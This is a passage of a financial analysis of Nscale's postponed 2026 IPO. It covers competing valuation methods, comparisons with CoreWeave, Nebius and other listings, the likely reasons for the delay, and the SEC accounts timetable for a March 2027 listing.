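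Nscale could get closer to Meta's terms if a financially stronger company guaranteed the rent. In 2025, Google guaranteed up to $3.2 billion that Fluidstack, another of Anthropic's suppliers, owed to the data centre owner TeraWulf, which made it easier for TeraWulf to borrow. Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion in its own IPO, could also help by paying part of the Nscale contract in advance. Paying a tenth would give Nscale about $4.5 billion, 50% more than it hoped to raise by listing. Anthropic would probably ask for a lower rent in return, but it would also lose more if it left the contract.

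## Setting the price and choosing the date

Nscale's management hoped the IPO would value the company at more than $30 billion. In October a group of investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. Both sides had the same prospectus, so they must have disagreed mainly about how much of the $103.4 billion in contracts would turn into profit and how soon. Nscale postponed the listing instead of accepting the lower price.

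### Comparison with listed neoclouds

To price a listing, banks usually start with similar companies that are already publicly traded. They divide each company's market value by some measure of its business, such as revenue, and apply the ratio to the company being listed. For a company growing as fast as Nscale, last year's revenue is out of date, so it makes more sense to use the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

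| Company and date | Market value | Latest reported quarter's revenue, times four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave at its IPO, March 2025 | $23 billion | $3.0 billion | 7.7 |
| CoreWeave, 31 December 2025 | $36 billion | $5.5 billion | 6.5 |
| Nebius, 31 December 2025 | $21 billion | $0.6 billion | 36 |

Nebius had a much higher ratio because it had recently signed contracts with Microsoft and Meta worth about $20 billion and had delivered very little of what they covered. The ratio therefore depends mostly on how much growth investors expect. Nscale's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is $668 million. Nscale would be worth $4.3 billion at CoreWeave's year-end ratio and $24 billion at Nebius's. Nebius is the better match because Nscale's revenue is also small relative to its contracts, but a bank that wants to please its client would choose Nebius even if it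 were the worse match.

Debt also distorts the comparison. CoreWeave owed about $19 billion in September 2025 and had $2 billion in cash. Someone buying the whole business would take on that debt, so its full price at the end of 2025 was about $53 billion, or 9.7 times revenue.

The share prices used for comparison also have to be recent. At its peak in June 2025, CoreWeave was worth nearly $90 billion, about 23 times its annualised revenue. Six months later the ratio was 6.5, although revenue had kept growing. The year-end ratios above are too old to price an IPO in 2027, especially as both stocks fell again in November 2026. They are more useful for showing how much the ratios of two neoclouds can differ on the same day.

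### Cash flows discounted for time and risk

The second method is to estimate what shareholders will eventually get, then reduce that amount to account for the wait and the risk. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year will pay $1 today for $1.73 in three years.

Suppose Nscale reaches its illustrative $13.6 billion a year in adjusted earnings by the start of 2030, and the business is then worth $100 billion, about seven times those earnings. If it owes lenders $50 billion, its shares are worth the other $50 billion. Discounted at 20% a year for three years, that is $28.9 billion at the start of 2027, close to the valuation management wanted. The multiple, the debt and the discount rate are invented, and the table shows how the share value changes when one assumption changes at a time.

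| Change | Value of today's shares |
|---|---|
| None | $28.9 billion |
| Investors want 25% a year | $25.6 billion |
| Everything happens a year later | $24.1 billion |
| Nscale first has to sell $6 billion of new shares | $22.9 billion |
| Earnings are 20% lower | $17.4 billion |

The last change lowers the value of the shares most because the debt stays at $50 billion. When the business is worth 20% less, the shares lose 40% of their value. Two careful investors can therefore value the shares at $29 billion and $17 billion even though their forecasts of Nscale's earnings differ by only a fifth.

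The method can mislead because the final value includes a large assumption that is easy to miss. In 2030 the present contracts would have perhaps four years left on average and would bring in about $54 billion. The other $46 billion of the $100 billion has to come from renewals and new customers, using chips that will be several years old by then. It is worth asking how much of the result in any such calculation comes from existing contracts.

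### Value per megawatt

Investors also value data centre companies by their power capacity, because electricity is scarce and megawatts are easier to compare than profit forecasts. Excluding convertible notes, Nscale's loans roughly equalled its cash in September, so the value of its shares approximates the value of the whole business. The CoreWeave column uses the value of the whole business at the end of 2025, $53 billion, and its capacity in September 2025.

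| Capacity counted | Nscale at $17.5 billion | Nscale at $30 billion | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (Nscale about 70 MW) | $250 million per MW | $429 million per MW | $90 million per MW |
| Contracted (Nscale 1,370 MW) | $12.8 million per MW | $21.9 million per MW | $18.3 million per MW |
| Owned or "controlled" (Nscale 10,000 MW) | $1.8 million per MW | $3.0 million per MW | Not comparable |

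Nscale looks very expensive in the first row and very cheap in the last, so a price per megawatt is useful only if the reader knows which kind of megawatt it refers to.

Of the three measures, contracted capacity is the most favorable to Nscale, but a buyer still has to pay for the part that hasn't been built. If each missing megawatt costs $40 million to build and equip, Nscale needs $52 billion more, and CoreWeave needed $92 billion at the end of 2025. Adding these amounts to the price of each business gives about $50 million per finished megawatt for CoreWeave, $51 million for Nscale at the investors' price of $17.5 billion, and $60 million at management's price of $30 billion.

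### The valuations reported in 2026

| Date | Valuation | Latest quarter's revenue | Valuation divided by four times that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (private round) | $14.6 billion | $11.7 million | 312 |
| August | Up to $25 billion | About $104 million | 60 |
| September | $30 billion to $35 billion | About $104 million | 72 to 84 |
| October (investors' suggestion) | $16 billion to $19 billion | About $104 million | 39 to 46 |
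| October range, with third-quarter revenue | $16 billion to $19 billion | $166.9 million | 24 to 28 |

The increase between August and September is consistent with Nscale's signing of the Anthropic contract on 26 August. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* repeated the $35 billion figure when Nscale filed publicly, although the company had not set a price range.

In October 李 reported that Nscale had sought a valuation of about $30 billion, but that investors thought buyers would more readily accept $16 billion to $19 billion after the failed IPO of Firmus, an Australian developer of AI data centres. That range was below the August figure, which predated Nscale's largest contract, with Anthropic. The investors either gave Nscale little credit for that contract or had become much more cautious about the rest of its business.

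They were also bargaining, since funds that may buy shares have an incentive to suggest a low price. They usually want an IPO discount, often 10% to 15%, for buying a stock with no trading history. With a 15% discount, an offer of $16 billion to $19 billion implies that they valued Nscale at about $19 billion to $22 billion.

The ratios fell from 312 to below 30 in eight months, mostly because revenue grew. If quarterly revenue reaches $350 million, which seems possible given the active contracts, a valuation of $17.5 billion would be 12.5 times annualised revenue, and $30 billion would be 21 times. Those ratios would no longer look extreme compared with those of CoreWeave and Nebius at the end of 2025.

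Mixing up reporting periods can badly distort such ratios. Dividing $35 billion by first-half revenue of $140.6 million gives 249, which overstates the ratio because it treats half a year's revenue as a full year's. 金融界's *行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026) gives the nine-month revenue of $307.5 million as the third quarter's. Multiplying that figure by four to estimate annual revenue produces a ratio of 28, when the correct ratio is 52.

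### The case for $30 billion and the case for $17 billion

The best argument for the high price is that it is low relative to the value of Nscale's contracts. At $30 billion, a buyer pays 29 cents for each dollar of contract value. CoreWeave's IPO buyers paid about 85 cents, counting its unearned contract revenue at the end of 2024 and the OpenAI contract it signed shortly before listing. Microsoft can pay its bills, as can Anthropic for now, and Nscale's revenue grew by about 60% in the third quarter. The buyers of Nscale's convertible notes also insisted on a valuation cap of $30 billion, which would have been pointless unless they thought a higher price was possible.

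The case for the low price is that those contracts are much further from producing revenue than CoreWeave's were. CoreWeave had more than 250,000 GPUs running when it listed, ten times as many as Nscale had in August. Only 6% of Nscale's contract value was active in November, and the Anthropic campus still lacked financing. The cap on the notes is also weak evidence of value, because an investor gives up little by asking for protection against an unlikely price.

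The two sides differ most about Anthropic. A buyer at $30 billion has to assume that Nscale will finance the campus on tolerable terms and open it before Anthropic gives up on it, while a buyer at $17 billion can allow for a good chance that Nscale won't manage this. They also differ about rents in the 2030s. If computing power is still scarce when the first contracts end, Nscale can rent out paid-off machines and buildings at a large profit, but if it is plentiful, Nscale may earn little more from the contracts than it needs to repay its lenders.

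The lower range was the better estimate in the autumn of 2026. Nscale would be worth $30 billion only if both the Anthropic project and the later renewals went well, and a buyer at that price could have expected very little extra return for the risk that one of them would not. Signed financing for the campus would justify a considerably higher value, even before Nscale finished building it.

### How similar companies fared

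CoreWeave cut the size of its IPO twice. PYMNTS's *Nscale Aims to Raise $2.7 Billion to Build AI Infrastructure* reports that the company first reduced its target from about $4 billion to $2.7 billion during a stock market slump. It then raised about $1.5 billion, according to Data Centre Review, after selling fewer shares than planned at $40 each, below its range of $47 to $55. The shares closed at $40 on the first day, passed $180 in June and ended 2025 at about $72. At that price, investors who bought in the IPO were up 79% after nine months, and those who bought at the peak were down about 60%.

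Fermi, the Texan developer that listed in October 2025, is closer to Nscale in one respect, since it went public with a planned campus and no revenue. Its shares cost $21 in the IPO and rose by more than half on the first day. In December its first prospective tenant withdrew from an agreement to help pay for construction, and the shares dropped by about a third in a day, to less than half the IPO price. Nscale has running data centres and signed contracts, so its shares wouldn't fall as far if a prospective tenant withdrew. But Fermi's fall shows how much a campus developer's value can depend on one tenant.

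In July 2026 Csquare had to sell its shares below its price range, although its data centres already have customers. This suggests that buyers were particular about what they paid for data centres well before the autumn. Firmus then failed to list.

Anthropic, by contrast, raised about $81 billion on 19 November at $83 a share, and the stock rose 17% on its first day, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above it on 4 December, according to Fortune. Investors were plainly willing to put money into AI companies in November. But Anthropic sells AI models to a huge number of customers and does not have to build a power plant before its main customer pays, so its success is weak evidence of demand for Nscale's shares.

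Eastmoney reports that investors sold shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius heavily in November, and that both were still well below their earlier highs in early December. If Nebius loses 30% of its value, a bank that values Nscale by comparison with Nebius has to lower its valuation by 30% too. Fund managers can also ask why they should buy a company with a few dozen megawatts running when CoreWeave, with far more, has just become cheaper.

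### From September to March

On 21 August PYMNTS reported that the IPO could take place as soon as September. Nscale filed publicly that month but did not start its roadshow. On 19 October, according to 李, Nscale was still answering the SEC's comments on the prospectus and had not made a final decision about the offering.

The Telegraph reported on 10 November that executives were considering a pause until 2027. Nscale amended its prospectus two days later. The amendment was compatible with a delay, although it looked like a sign that the company was pressing ahead. Nscale could not have completed an IPO with that document, because it contained only estimates for the third quarter and the June accounts had been too old for a listing since 11 November. The filing kept the process going with the SEC and disclosed the new debt to investors.

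On 3 December Bloomberg reported that Nscale was now aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March. Reports on 4 December gave the same timing and no firmer date.

### Why Nscale waited

东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to unsteady investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to obstacles at building sites in Britain, Norway and elsewhere.

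Confidence is the more convincing explanation, if it means confidence in companies like Nscale. Investors in general were still buying new shares. According to Bloomberg data that 杨 cites, the year's IPOs had raised $161.4 billion by mid-September, and Anthropic's IPO alone raised half as much. The November fall in neocloud shares cannot have started the problem, because investors had suggested the lower price in October, but it probably ended any hope of closing the price gap before Christmas.

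The construction problems are too small to explain the price gap on their own. Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton, which Wheatley described at the time as a possible risk to the IPO, affected less than 4% of Nscale's contracted capacity. Such setbacks did more harm by making investors doubt Monarch's schedule, where far more money is at stake.

The calendar also limited when Nscale could list. After the June accounts expired on 11 November, it needed complete accounts for the third quarter. If it had finished them by late November, its roadshow would have run into Thanksgiving, and few companies price an IPO after the middle of December. Before that, it would have had to compete with the $81 billion Anthropic sale for fund managers' time. These constraints explain a delay from October to January, but not a delay to March.

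Price is the best explanation for the postponement. A company can list in a nervous market, even with construction projects running late, if its owners accept a low enough valuation, as CoreWeave's did in 2025. Nscale's owners had an unusually strong reason to refuse one, though that reason depends on whether the investors' valuation range included the new money.

Press reports usually give a company's value after the IPO. If the range of $16 billion to $19 billion did so, it would include $3 billion of new shares and nearly $4 billion of shares for the noteholders, assuming they convert at a 15% discount. The existing shares would then be worth $9 billion to $12 billion. At the price investors paid in March, those shares, including the ones Nscale issued for the Monarch site, were worth about $15.4 billion. Aker and the other March investors would have lost 22% to 41% on their shares, in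 a year when the company's contracts nearly tripled. If the range applied only to the existing shares, these investors would have gained 4% to 24%.

### What Nscale could have done instead

Nscale could have cut the price. To raise $3 billion, it would have had to sell 10% of the company at a post-IPO valuation of $30 billion, but 17% at $17.5 billion. If Nscale is worth $30 billion, selling the extra 7 percentage points would have cost the existing owners about $2.1 billion, besides what they would have lost to the noteholders. If it is worth $17.5 billion, they would have lost nothing by selling at that price. A low share price can also recover, and CoreWeave's shareholders did well after a low one, but Nscale would get no more money for the shares it had already sold.

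A smaller offering would have limited the damage of selling at a low price. At a valuation of $17.5 billion, Nscale could raise $1.5 billion by selling only 8.6% of the company, then sell more shares later at a better price. But lenders might provide about two dollars for each dollar from the owners, so raising $1.5 billion less would leave Nscale with about $4.5 billion less to build with. A small offering also leaves few shares to trade, which makes the price more volatile, and many more shares become available when the 180-day restriction on existing owners ends. CoreWeave's shares lost about a third of their value in three days in August 2025, when it published its results just before a similar restriction expired.

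A third possibility was to raise more money privately. Nscale had sold $3.36 billion of convertible notes in September, and some investors prefer a privately negotiated deal to an IPO. They generally want something in return for holding shares they can't easily sell, commonly preference shares, whose owners get their money back before ordinary shareholders do. The company can then announce a high valuation, but its other owners take more of the risk. For instance, a fund might pay $2 billion for preference shares at a valuation of $25 billion. If Nscale were later sold and $12.5 billion remained after its debts were paid, the fund would still get its $2 billion back, and the ordinary shareholders would bear the entire loss.

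Waiting lets Nscale avoid listing at a bad price, but it brings in no money. Nscale was losing about $93 million a month from operations in the first nine months of 2026, so four more months at that rate would add about $370 million in losses. According to Eastmoney, the hiring slowdown is to last until the IPO is complete, so a delay would prolong it too. Lost time at Monarch is a bigger problem. If the lenders want to see the IPO money before they commit, delaying the listing by four months would also delay the financing by four months.

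In return, Nscale should have better evidence to show investors by March, with more chips running and another two quarters of revenue, even if the second is only an estimate. It might also have a signed loan for the campus, which would help the price more than either the chips or the revenue. But share prices could fall further. If Nscale were worth $12 billion after a March IPO, it would have to sell 25% of the company to raise $3 billion.

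Waiting until March was reasonable, because the September notes had left Nscale with enough cash to cover its ordinary losses, and investors were asking fair questions that it could partly answer after a few more months. A second postponement would be much harder to justify, because by the summer of 2027 Nscale should be paying for most of Anthropic's building, and investors would know that it could not wait for a better price.

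### The accounts for a March listing

The SEC limits the age of accounts to 135 days, except that third-quarter accounts can be used until 45 days after 31 December. This leaves certain windows in the year when a company's accounts are recent enough to use.

| Date the registration takes effect | Most recent accounts Nscale needs |
|---|---|
| Up to 11 November 2026 | Half-year to 30 June 2026 |
| 12 November 2026 to mid-February 2027 | Nine months to 30 September 2026 |
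| Mid-February to 14 May 2027 | Full year 2026, audited |
| 15 May to 12 August 2027 | Full year 2026, audited, and the quarter to 31 March 2027 |

A March listing falls in the third window, so Nscale would have to show audited accounts for 2025 and 2026. Bloomberg's sources said the listing could also come earlier. An IPO in January or early February would need only the nine-month accounts, which Nscale should be able to finish in December, but buyers would not have an audit of 2026, when the company took on nearly all its debt.

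CoreWeave followed the March timetable in 2025. It filed publicly on 3 March with audited accounts for 2024 and set its IPO price on 27 March. Nscale has been through several rounds of SEC comments, which should save time, but its accounts for 2026 will be unusually complicated to audit.

If KPMG finishes the audit in the first week of March, the SEC staff could take a week or two to review the new figures. A short roadshow would then end just before Good Friday, 26 March, when the exchange is closed. Only three trading days remain in the quarter after the holiday. If the audit finished two weeks late, the IPO would move into April, although Nscale could still use the same accounts until 14 May.
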